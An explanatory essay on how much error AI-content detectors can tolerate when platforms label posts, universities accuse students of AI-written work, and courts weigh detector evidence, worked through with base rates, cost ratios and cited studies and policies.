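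The correction improves the total but doesn't show which pages the detector misclassified. In a collection of 10,000 pages with the rates in the example above, the detector flags 2,700 pages, of which AI wrote 2,400 and people wrote 300. It also misses 933 AI pages among the 7,300 it does not flag. From the 2,700 flags, the formula recovers the correct total of 3,333 AI pages. In a disclaimer on the first page of their study, Russell and colleagues say that they do not assert who or what wrote any particular article and that readers should not treat the results as accusations.

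## How much error can platforms tolerate when they label content?

Russell and colleagues could publish totals without accusing any individual journalist, but a platform that puts an AI label on a post makes a public claim about that post, usually next to its uploader's name. A wrong label does less harm than a false accusation of cheating, but platforms can make such errors far more often than universities can.

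Suppose people upload 100 million human-made items a day to a platform whose detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The platform then wrongly labels 100,000 items a day. If the errors are independent, a photographer who posts one picture a day has a 31% chance of at least one wrong label within a year. But if a tenth of all uploads are AI-made and the detector catches 90% of these, it also labels 10 million AI items a day, so 99% of its labels are correct. At the 2% false-positive ceiling calculated earlier for labelling, with a cost ratio of 5, the platform would wrongly label 2 million items a day.

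Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that in 29 days of October 2024 users saw the company's "AI info" label on more than 330 million items on Instagram and more than 360 million on Facebook. If 1% of the Instagram labels were wrong, more than 3.3 million items would have been mislabeled.

### What each error costs

A wrong label can damage a creator's reputation even if the platform does nothing else. When Meta's labels first appeared on artists' and photographers' own work, the creators had to defend themselves against commenters who accused them of using AI, according to the trade site Social Media Today. Some platforms also reduce the reach of AI content, which can cost a creator income.

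A missed label harms viewers. In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa that got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it, and the company later maintained that it needed no AI label. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, overturned that decision in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. It ruled that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label, which Meta uses for content that could deceive people on important matters.

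*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) looked for such misses on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers examined 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", and judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning fakes that a viewer could take for genuine. That is 11%, close to the 10% base rate in the example above, although the sample does not represent whole platforms. Platforms had labelled 14 of the 43, or 33%. With so few deepfakes, the true share labelled could be between about 20% and 48%.

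The audit provides much less information about wrong labels. Five of the 323 posts that the researchers did not classify as generated or manipulated had an AI label. These could be wrong labels or AI posts that the researchers failed to recognise, so at most about 1.5% of the 323 were wrongly labelled.

### Labels from provenance data

In May 2024, Meta began labelling images "Made with AI" if it found industry-standard AI markers in the file or the uploader disclosed AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on their photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests by the photography site PetaPixel in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" of a photo triggered the label.

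In July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info". PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that retouching tools had left the same markers as image generators. The metadata correctly recorded that someone had used an AI tool, and no detector had misjudged the pictures, but the words "Made with AI" were misleading as a description of the whole picture.

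If the markers show that AI created an item, Meta now puts the label on the post. If they show only that AI modified it, viewers have to open a menu to find out. Complaints have continued. *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, September 2026) described users' reports that removing a photo's background in the design program Canva had triggered a label, while AI-generated images had none. The site guesses that Meta's system is reading metadata or processing traces.

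Platforms that rely on provenance data also miss a lot of AI content, because anyone can remove the metadata, for instance by taking a screenshot. They miss content even when the data is intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to the four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

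| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

Only two of the files, both from the video company Luma, lacked machine-readable signals. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of the other files (65%) and missed the other 18. TikTok, for example, labelled neither of the files from OpenAI's tools, although both contained signed provenance data. Platforms could fix this kind of miss without accepting more false positives.

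### Labels from the uploader

Uploaders added about 40% of the AI labels that the audit found on Instagram and TikTok. These labels are probably the least likely to be wrong, since few people have a reason to label their own photograph as AI-made. But someone who wants to deceive viewers will not add one. The Haifa video went unlabelled partly for this reason. The Oversight Board found that Meta labelled video only if the uploader disclosed AI use or someone referred the post to the company's policy staff, and it judged this inadequate for the volume of AI content in a war.

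Platforms' disclosure rules also leave gaps. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked in August 2026, X did not require uploaders to disclose AI use, and Instagram required it only for realistic video and audio. Instagram's December 2026 enforcement changes also apply to realistic images.

### Labels from a detector

A detector can find AI content that has no metadata and that the uploader hasn't disclosed, but it is the only one of these methods that can label a picture as AI-made when it was made without any AI tool. Until recently, platforms made little public use of detectors. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025) found no clear evidence that social media platforms were using them to label content.

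Pinterest first relied on markers in photo metadata to identify AI images, according to IPTC, the standards body that defines the markers. In *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025), the company announced a label for images it detects "may have been generated or modified" with AI. Mahas (2025), in *Pinterest Introduces Gen AI Labels for Enhanced User Control*, reports that the system now examines the picture as well as its metadata, so it can label images without markers, and that creators can appeal.

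A Reddit complaint quoted in 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* suggests that a platform can repeatedly mislabel the same person's work. Pinterest removed the "AI modified" label each time the user appealed, then put it on the user's next pictures. If the detector is reacting to this artist's style, its errors cluster by artist, as the open Pangram model's errors clustered by website. A platform can check for this by counting successful appeals per account as well as per item.

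YouTube began using its own detector in May 2026, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. If a creator does not state whether a video uses AI and the detector finds significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube adds a label. The creator can usually remove it by changing the video's disclosure setting. But YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* says creators cannot remove labels based on C2PA metadata, the use of YouTube's own AI tools or a manual review.

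Under this arrangement, a false positive does little harm to an honest creator, who can correct it in a few clicks. A dishonest creator can remove a correct label the same way, although YouTube can delete the videos of people who consistently fail to disclose AI use or suspend them from its revenue-sharing programme. The detector is therefore better at catching people who forgot to disclose than people who meant to deceive.

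### A stated error rate from music streaming

The French music service Deezer analyses the audio of the tracks it receives and tags those it identifies as fully AI-generated. Deezer (2026) reports that it tagged over 13.4 million in 2025. Unlike Pinterest and YouTube, the company publishes an error rate. Deezer's *Detect AI music*, which offers the technology to other companies, claims a false-positive rate below 0.01%.

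MusicRadar's *A first step in making sure that these tracks don't dilute* reports that AI generates about 75,000 of the tracks Deezer receives each day, or 44%. People therefore supply about 95,000 a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would wrongly tag about 10 of these a day, or about 3,500 a year. Assuming it catches 90% of AI tracks, tagging is worthwhile even if wrongly tagging a human track is about 7,000 times as bad as missing an AI one.

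If the true error rate were 0.1% rather than 0.01%, Deezer would wrongly tag 95 tracks a day, but tagging would still be justified even if a wrong tag were 700 times as bad as a miss. Deezer has a commercial reason to quote a low figure, though. It could support its figure by testing its detector on music released before AI generators existed and publishing the results. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take 30,000 such tracks, and Deezer's catalogue has far more of them.

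A single flag from the same detector is weaker evidence when the detector has checked a whole playlist. In June 2026 Deezer released a free tool that checks playlists from other streaming services. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a playlist of 1,000 human-made tracks has about a 10% chance of getting at least one false flag. A listener who sees a single flagged track in a long playlist should therefore be more cautious than one who sees twenty.

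### What labels do to viewers

Platforms label content so that viewers can judge it better. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels have that effect in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts and decided whether each post's claim was true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each group was split evenly between true and false claims.

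The researchers split the participants into three groups. One saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. The third saw labeling errors on a third of the images, with some human-made images labeled and some AI images unlabeled. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the one that did not.

| Post | Participants' judgments when labels were present |
|---|---|
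| False claim, AI image | More accurate |
| True claim, AI image | Less accurate |
| False claim, human-made image | Less accurate |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true. This helped slightly with false claims that had AI images, of which participants rejected 84.9% when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Overall, however, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, on which 0 means guessing, while people who saw no labels scored 0.47. The difference is only just statistically significant.

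Missed labels made participants more likely to believe false claims with AI images, compared with a group that saw correct labels. Wrong labels on human-made images had no significant effect, but only two posts in six had such labels, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Other research has also found that unlabelled items can gain credibility. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that when only some false stories have a warning, readers become more likely to believe the rest, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. Those studies concern warnings about false content, not AI labels. In an experiment on news headlines that Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect from AI labels. The effect may therefore depend on whether the label is on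 a picture or on text.

The evidence that a label lowers trust in the labelled item is more consistent. Altay and Gilardi found that readers trusted headlines with AI labels less, even if the headlines were true or written by people, because they assumed that AI had written the whole article. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy in a nationally representative sample of British adults. However, an experiment by Li and Yang found no significant effect on the perceived accuracy of articles.

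Jakesch and colleagues tested a situation closer to a creator's. They showed participants human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some to AI. This lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, which is what platform users normally expect. Artists may face a similar loss, since *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites evidence that people rate a work lower after learning that AI made it.

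Viewers do not seem to share the assumption that a wrong label is five times as bad as a missed one. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked which error was worse, 47.5% of participants rated them equally bad, 33.6% said the unlabelled AI image was worse and 17.4% said the wrongly labelled human one was. But participants answered as viewers, and a wrong label mostly harms creators, so a platform that set its threshold by polling viewers would leave out that harm.

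Viewers may also lose trust in labels that contain no errors. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 48.9% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled, although being asked about errors may have prompted the suspicion. Three quarters of those who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

### Wording and consequences

The label "AI-generated" describes how an item was made, while "May have been generated or modified with AI" describes the evidence and can be true even of a human-made picture. The softer wording reduces the harm of a wrong label, but it also tells viewers less when the label is right. It therefore lets platforms tolerate more wrong labels only if it reduces the harm to creators proportionally more than the benefit to viewers.

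A vague label with details behind a click does not solve this problem, because hardly anyone clicks. In the October 2024 data, Instagram displayed its label over a trillion times and recorded about 60 million clicks or similar actions, about 6 per 100,000 views. Nearly everyone who saw "AI info" learned only that AI had something to do with the post.

Some labels describe how an item was made, and others warn that it could mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises experiments in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels stating only an AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels that warned of harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. A detector alone cannot justify such a warning, because whether an image is AI-generated does not determine whether the story it illustrates is true.

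The cost ratio depends much more on what the platform does with a flag than on the wording. The next table uses the same detector as before, with a 90% catch rate and a 10% base rate, and illustrative cost ratios that rise as the consequences become more serious.

| Consequence of a flag | Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio needed | FPR ceiling | Wrong flags per 100 million human uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
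| "May contain AI" | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10 million |
| "AI-generated" | 5 | 45 | 2% | 2 million |
| Removal from recommendations | 20 | 180 | 0.5% | 500,000 |
| Loss of payment | 100 | 900 | 0.1% | 100,000 |

The last column gives break-even points, so a sensible cap would be well below them. A platform can also use more than one threshold, adding a cautious note at one score and withholding recommendations only at a much higher one.

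Actual consequences vary as widely as those in the table. YouTube states that a label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or earnings. Deezer removes tagged tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Ross (2026), in *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*, reports that the company stopped payment because of fraud, which suggests that it does not withhold money because of the AI tag alone. That is a sensible safeguard, since a human musician whose music is wrongly tagged would lose some exposure but not royalties.

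In September 2026, Instagram announced limits on the reach of unlabelled profiles that feature AI-generated people (MediaPost, *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, 2026). On 2 December it extended this approach to individual posts, and people who do not label realistic AI images and videos will lose their place in recommendations (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators request a review. Hutchinson thinks the change could produce more false positives.

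The policy gives people a good reason to label AI content, but it also makes each wrong flag more harmful. If Instagram mistakes a photographer's real picture for AI, the photographer could ask for a review and wait, or presumably add a false AI label to stay in recommendations. If many chose the false label, Instagram would count their pictures as correctly disclosed AI content and underestimate its error rate.

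Detectors also face a lower base rate than the platform as a whole if provenance data and uploaders' disclosures have already identified the easy cases. In the example above, the platform receives about 11 million AI items a day. If metadata and disclosures identify 60% of them, the detector has to find the remaining 4.4 million among the same 100 million human uploads, and the ceiling for an "AI-generated" label falls from 2% to 0.8%. If the detector catches only half of these harder items, the ceiling is about 0.4%. Better provenance data would therefore make it harder to justify labels based on a detector alone.

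### Labelling laws

The EU, China and California all have laws on marking or disclosing AI content, but none sets a maximum error rate for detectors.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their output, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. People who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity, an exception that could cover many social media users.

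A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks such as harm to elections, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to reduce them. Measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that neither the law nor its guidance specifies which detection methods platforms should use or how they should deal with wrong labels. Outsiders cannot easily check how platforms label content, because the EU's public database of moderation decisions cannot be filtered for labels on these four platforms.

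China's Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, are more specific. They tell platforms to match the wording of a label to the evidence behind it:

| Evidence the platform has | What the label tells viewers |
|---|---|
| The file's metadata contains an AI marker | The content is AI-generated |
| No marker, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
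| Neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

This fits the reasoning behind the cost ratio, because the weakest evidence leads to the most cautious claim. One grade seems too cautious, since an uploader who admits to using AI is usually telling the truth. The bottom grade covers evidence of very different strength, from a visible watermark to a detector's uncertain result. A platform with a poor detector could therefore label many human-made pictures "suspected" without breaking the rule. The grades help only if viewers notice the difference between "is" and "suspected", which none of the experiments described above tested.

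California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to offer the public a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered an image, video or recording. Such a tool can look for the provider's hidden marks instead of judging how the content looks, so it should rarely flag human work. But it can't recognise another company's output, so a user who gets no match learns very little about whether the item is AI-made.

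A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extends the law to large platforms from January 2027. They will have to show users any standard provenance data in a file and must not knowingly remove it. That would be a considerable change, because most of the original signals were gone when Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files from the four platforms. The main exceptions were marks that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could still read.

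## How much error can an accusation of academic misconduct tolerate?

A student wrongly accused of cheating can lose a degree, whereas a photographer whose work is wrongly labeled can lose some trust and perhaps some income. This is why the earlier example used a cost ratio of 99 and a false-positive ceiling of 0.1% for accusations. Turnitin promises only a false-positive rate below 1%. Whether a university should act on such flags depends on how much harm each error does and on what happens to a student after a flag.

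### What a wrong accusation costs

The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* lists a warning, probation, suspension and expulsion as possible penalties for undergraduates who break the rules. At some universities, students can lose their degrees if a detector scores their thesis above 20%.

An accusation can harm even students who are cleared. CELT warns that it can change how students see their university and their own future as scholars, and that they may have to prove their innocence in an unfamiliar process. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that the burden of proof formally lies with the university, but that students who fear the consequences of silence try to disprove the charge anyway. Brewton-Parker Christian University, one of their examples, makes students "responsible for proving" that their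 work is original. An honest student may be unable to do this, because writing an essay alone leaves little evidence that the student had no help.

Detection also affects students whom nobody accuses. In a committee report on AI in teaching (MIT, 2026), students said they feared wrongful accusations, and instructors said that policing AI use was harming their relationship with students. The ceiling formula leaves out these harms, which would exist to some degree even if the detector never made a mistake.

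### What missed cheating costs

The MIT committee found that AI can already produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum. It warned that unrestricted use could weaken confidence in grades and credentials.

The committee worried more about lost learning. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Those with unguided access to AI did much better on practice problems but scored lower on an exam they took without it in the same session. The trial is evidence that AI use can harm learning, but it supports using detectors only if they deter some students from using AI in this way.

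The harms of missed cheating grow as cheating becomes more common. One undetected AI essay in a class of 30 hardly changes what a grade means, while ten make the grades nearly useless for comparing students. A university with widespread cheating therefore has reason to accept a higher false-positive rate, both because the base rate is higher and because each miss may do more harm.

Treating a wrong accusation as 99 times as harmful as a missed AI-written essay is a judgment, because nobody has measured the two harms on one scale. That ratio is meant for cases with a serious penalty, and it would be much lower for an informal talk with an instructor.

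### Wrong flags across a university

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, four months after its release. *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) gives as one reason that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Its vice provost, Davis (2026), told instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* that Turnitin had analysed 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. At a false positive rate of 1%, it had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them by mistake.

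Both universities applied the false-positive rate to every paper, although it covers only human-written ones. If AI had written a tenth of the assessments at Washington State, the estimate of wrong flags would fall to about 1,340. Neither university reports how many wrong flags led to accusations, which could be far fewer if most instructors ignored the scores or checked them.

The number of wrong flags also does not show how far to trust any one of them. A university can estimate that without knowing the base rate, because it can count its flags:

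share of flags that are wrong ≤ FPR / share of papers flagged

According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023), Turnitin reported flagging 10.3% of the first 65 million papers it checked as containing at least 20% AI text. If its false-positive rate was at most 1%, then at most one in ten of those flags was wrong. That is accurate enough for a statistic about AI use, but if universities had punished every flagged student, up to one in ten of them would have been innocent.

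Davis reports that 33% of the AI cases before Washington State's hearing boards in 2023–2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted a detector result and no other evidence. The boards found only that the evidence was insufficient, so this figure does not show that a third of the students were innocent. The university describes its ban on using a detector as the sole evidence as an existing policy, so many instructors seem to have either not known the rule or ignored it. The rule protected students from a finding of guilt, but they still had to go through a hearing.

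### Repeated tests of one student

Each paper a student hands in gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. If the errors are independent and the false-positive rate is f, the chance that an honest student gets at least one wrong flag in n papers is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a 1% false-positive rate and 40 papers, that is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. About 6% of honest students would get two or more.

The table gives the same calculation for other rates. The 0.51% rate comes from a Turnitin white paper that Pangram quotes, and the 0.004% figure is Pangram's own claim for academic essays.

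| False-positive rate | Wrong flags in 148,547 human-written papers | Honest students with a wrong flag in 40 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,485 | 33% |
| 0.51% | 758 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 149 | 3.9% |
| 0.004% | 6 | 0.16% |

A university might want no more than 1% of honest students to be falsely flagged during their degree. The false-flag rate per paper would then have to be about 0.025%, and the university would need to test the detector on about 12,000 human-written texts without a false flag to confirm it.

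Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Turnitin lists the kinds of human writing that its detector is more likely to flag, including text with little variation in structure, text that repeats itself and paraphrase that adds no new ideas. These can be habits, and a student who writes this way in one essay will probably do so in the next. Suppose the average false-positive rate is still 1%, but 5% of students have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of about 0.5%:

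| | 5% of students | Other 95% |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per paper | 10% | 0.53% |
| Average wrong flags in 40 papers | 4 | 0.2 |
| At least one wrong flag | 99% | 19% |
| Two or more wrong flags | 92% | 2% |

Fewer students get a wrong flag, 23% instead of 33%. But 5% of students get half of all the wrong flags, and each of them is almost certain to receive several. Non-native writers could be overrepresented in this group, although the evidence on current commercial detectors is mixed. In the admissions essays, wrong flags were spread across applicants about as evenly as independent errors would be, but those essays came from one selective programme and were checked with a different pair of detectors.

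Clustering also makes repeated flags misleading as evidence. Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI text, the base rate is 10% and an instructor sees two flags on one student's work. If the detector has a 1% false-positive rate for that student, the probability that AI wrote both papers is 99.9%. If its rate for that student is 10%, the probability is only 90%. A hearing board that treats a second flag as confirmation of the first will be most overconfident about the students the detector most often falsely flags.

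### How vendors trade one error for the other

Turnitin lets some AI text go undetected to reduce false accusations. In Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'*, Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, calls this trade-off core to the product's design. The company's current guide to its English detector, whose model it updated in October 2026, explains how the trade-off works.

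The detector scores each sentence from 0 to 1 based on the sentence and the text around it, and labels the sentence as AI if the score passes a threshold. The document's score is the percentage of sentences labeled as AI. The detector has hidden scores below 20% behind an asterisk since July 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin*, and instructors see no highlighting for those scores either. It can therefore label 19 sentences in a 100-sentence essay as AI without showing the instructor which ones. It also gives no score to English submissions with fewer than 300 words of prose.

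Turnitin also accepts missing more than 20% of AI text. It says that a document with a score of 50% could contain as much as 65% AI text, in which case the detector would have missed almost a quarter of that text.

The 20% rule removes scattered errors but not those that affect most of an essay, which are the most likely to lead to an accusation. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that in 2023 Turnitin put its false-positive rate for single sentences at around 4%. If these errors were independent, a human-written essay of 100 sentences would have less than one chance in 100 million of reaching 20 wrongly labelled sentences. The document rates that Turnitin reports are far higher than that, so the errors must be concentrated in certain essays. This fits the way the detector uses surrounding text. In a short paper, Turnitin says, the result is mostly "all or nothing" because the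 detector has only one segment to judge.

Before each update, Turnitin tests the detector on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. A sample that large could measure a false positive rate of about 0.5% to within 0.02 percentage points, yet the guide gives only an upper limit of 1%. According to the guide, the training data included second-language learners and less common subjects, but Turnitin gives no separate error rates for them there. A university with many such students cannot tell from the guide whether the limit holds for them.

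Pangram calls a false positive "far worse" than a miss, so in training it penalizes mistakes on human documents much more heavily than mistakes on AI ones. It publishes false positive rates by type of text, from zero on film scripts and political speeches to 0.23% on recipes. It advises against checking very short answers, mathematics and writing based on templates, which would exclude many lab reports and problem sets.

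Neither company states how many misses it considers as bad as one false positive. Under the earlier assumptions, a 1% false-positive rate is acceptable only if a false accusation is at most ten times as bad as a miss, while a 0.004% rate is acceptable if it is up to 2,500 times as bad.

### The case for using the best detectors

Universities that refuse to use detectors leave honest students to compete with classmates who have AI do their work. When Washington State cancelled its AI detection contract, faculty objected in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They described substantial unauthorised AI use, especially in online courses and writing-heavy programmes, and complained that the university had removed the tool mid-semester without warning.

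*Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes a professor's test of Pangram on a sample of his students' reading responses from seven years of one course. Pangram flagged none of the 278 responses that he counts as written before ChatGPT's launch, though the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 1.1%. It flagged 42% of the 50 responses he sampled from autumn 2025. Even with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, at least 97% of those flags would be right.

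The next term he told students that he was running Pangram on every response, gave zeros for AI-written work and reported students who lied about it. The share flagged in his sample fell to 6% (3 of 50 responses). The drop is too large to be chance, but he had also required students to submit their version histories, and he admits that some may just have become better at hiding their AI use. Many more students than usual dropped his courses in the first week, and his teaching evaluations were the lowest he had received since 2019. He concluded that the approach was unsustainable and plans to replace the written responses with brief contributions and in-class quizzes.

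Without the software, instructors will still suspect some essays of being machine-made, and their judgment may be worse than the detector's. Davis notes that even human experts can have false-positive rates of 4% or more, at least 40 times the ceiling for accusations. Human judgment can also vary with the instructor's opinion of the student. The University of Chicago, which supplies Pangram to its instructors, gives this as a reason to scan every submission instead of only the suspicious ones.

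Low error rates also weaken the best-known statistical objection to detectors, that nobody knows the base rate (the share of papers AI wrote). With a 1% false-positive rate, a flag is more likely wrong than right if AI wrote fewer than about 1.1% of the papers. With a 0.004% rate, that is true only if AI wrote fewer than about one paper in 22,500. An instructor can rule that out without a precise estimate.

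This argument applies only to detectors that independent tests have found to have low error rates, to long prose, and to courses that ban AI editing as well as drafting. It also holds only if students don't use an effective humanizer.

### The case against acting on any score

Bassett and colleagues argue that universities should not use AI detectors at all, mainly because nobody can check a result. A doctor can follow up a positive screening test with a biopsy, but no test can establish who wrote a particular essay. A plagiarism report, by contrast, points to a source that both sides can read. Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* makes the same comparison to explain why the university did not adopt the detector when Turnitin released it.

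Critics also object that vendors measure false-positive rates on essays written before chatbots, while today's students read AI text constantly and may have begun to write like it. If so, the published rates are too low, and the students most influenced by AI text would be wrongly flagged most often.

They apply the base-rate reasoning from the earlier examples to the same detector. Its flags are right less than half the time if AI wrote 1% of the papers, but 97.5% of the time if AI wrote 30%. They conclude that a score cannot meet the "balance of probabilities" because a university does not know what share of its papers AI wrote. Many universities use this standard of proof, which requires misconduct to be more likely than not. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* repeats the argument to the university's instructors.

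The conclusion is too strong, because at a 10% base rate a flag from this detector is right 90.9% of the time, which easily meets the "more likely than not" standard. The standard itself is the more serious problem. Acting whenever misconduct is more likely than not is the best rule only if r = 1, meaning that a false finding of guilt is no worse than a miss, and hardly anyone in this debate believes that. A university that applied the standard literally to detector scores could punish one innocent student for every ten guilty ones and still follow its own rules. The requirement for other evidence gives students protection that the standard of proof does not.

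Bassett and colleagues raise another objection that would apply even to a detector with no false positives. In their example, AI wrote 34 of 50 reports and the detector catches 23 of them, so 11 students get marks for AI work. They argue that such a detector mostly identifies students who are bad at using AI or cannot afford better tools. This is a fair complaint about how detectors treat students who cheat, but the detector still helps the 16 honest students. Removing the 23 detected reports reduces the AI-written share of graded reports from 68% to 41%.

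The MIT committee accepts that some detectors are reasonably accurate on purely AI-written text but recommends against relying on them. It expects an arms race between detectors and humanizers and thinks even low false-positive rates make students anxious. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's output as sufficient evidence.

Many universities have reached similar conclusions. Waterloo dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025. In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a Boise State committee found no case for adopting detectors. Ansari examined 55 policy documents, mostly from universities, and 23 of the documents took a position on detection. Sixteen rejected detectors, five allowed them only as an indicator and one required them. The sample is weighted towards the UK and includes some institutions several times, so it cannot show how common each position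 is.

The number of universities on one side does not settle whether the best current detectors are good enough. Vanderbilt made its decision in 2023. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites three studies as evidence that detectors are unreliable, all from 2023 and 2024. Vanderbilt and Washington State both based their calculations on a 1% false-positive rate. A university could agree with this reasoning and still find Pangram's claimed false-positive rate acceptable.

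### What happens after a flag

Both sides of the debate over bans agree that a detector's result is not enough on its own. The University of Chicago tells its instructors that a Pangram result alone is not enough to conclude that a student misused AI, and Turnitin's guide says that its percentage should not be the sole basis for action. The practical dispute is therefore whether a flag should be allowed to start an inquiry.

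Bassett and colleagues criticise Geneva College for investigating any paper with a Turnitin score of 25% or more, and say that such rules make it nearly certain that universities have found innocent students guilty. But the rule as they quote it only opens an investigation, so the number of innocent students it harms depends on how often investigators clear them.

Suppose being questioned harms an innocent student as much as one AI-written essay the detector misses harms others, and a wrongful finding adds 99 times that harm. If an inquiry finds a share w of innocent flagged students responsible, the cost ratio is r = 1 + 99w. The table uses the same 10% base rate and 90% catch rate, and assumes the inquiry correctly identifies every flagged student who used AI.

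| Innocent flagged students wrongly found responsible | Cost ratio | FPR ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All (the flag decides the case) | 100 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 21 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 6 | 1.7% |
| None | 1 | 10% |

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate is acceptable only if the inquiry clears at least ten of every eleven innocent students the detector flags. If instructors treat the flag as proof and look only for details that confirm it, as Bassett and colleagues fear, the inquiry will fall well short of that. A careful instructor might do better. In interviews at the University of Chicago, instructors said they used detectors as one signal among several, but these findings are preliminary and self-reported. Washington State's hearing results cannot show what share of flagged innocent students an inquiry clears, because the boards did not establish which students had used AI.

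Even when a flag only starts a conversation, the acceptable false-positive rate depends on the share of essays that AI wrote. If AI wrote 1% of the essays in a course, the highest acceptable false-positive rate is 0.9%, even if every inquiry reaches the correct finding. A 1% false-positive rate is therefore too high to justify questioning students in that course because of a flag.

The detector's false-positive rate on the university's own students is also unknown. Vanderbilt and Washington State both multiplied a general rate by the number of submissions, and neither gives a rate measured on its own old papers. The professor who tested his own course paid Pangram about $30. A university could run the same test on several thousand old essays to find out whether its rate is closer to 1% or 0.004%, and so whether to investigate a flag or ignore it.

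## How much error can courts tolerate in detector evidence?

Universities write their own rules for misconduct cases, but courts must apply rules of evidence that are older than detectors. Those rules determine whether a judge or jury may consider a detector's result, and the standard of proof determines how sure they must be before acting on it. Neither sets a maximum error rate. The rate a court can tolerate also depends on which side offered the disputed item.

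### Attacking an exhibit and defending one

A party can offer a detector's flag to show that the other side's recording, image or document is fake, or offer an unflagged result to show that its own exhibit is genuine.

A wrong flag can keep genuine evidence out of court. For instance, someone seeking protection from a violent partner might lose the recording of his threats. A missed forgery can be admitted and harm the person it incriminates. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules for US federal trials, reprinted an NBC News article on this danger in its agenda book for May 2026. In it, the Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel says his wife could cheaply clone his voice to fake a threatening message, and he thinks a judge would sign a restraining order against him every time.

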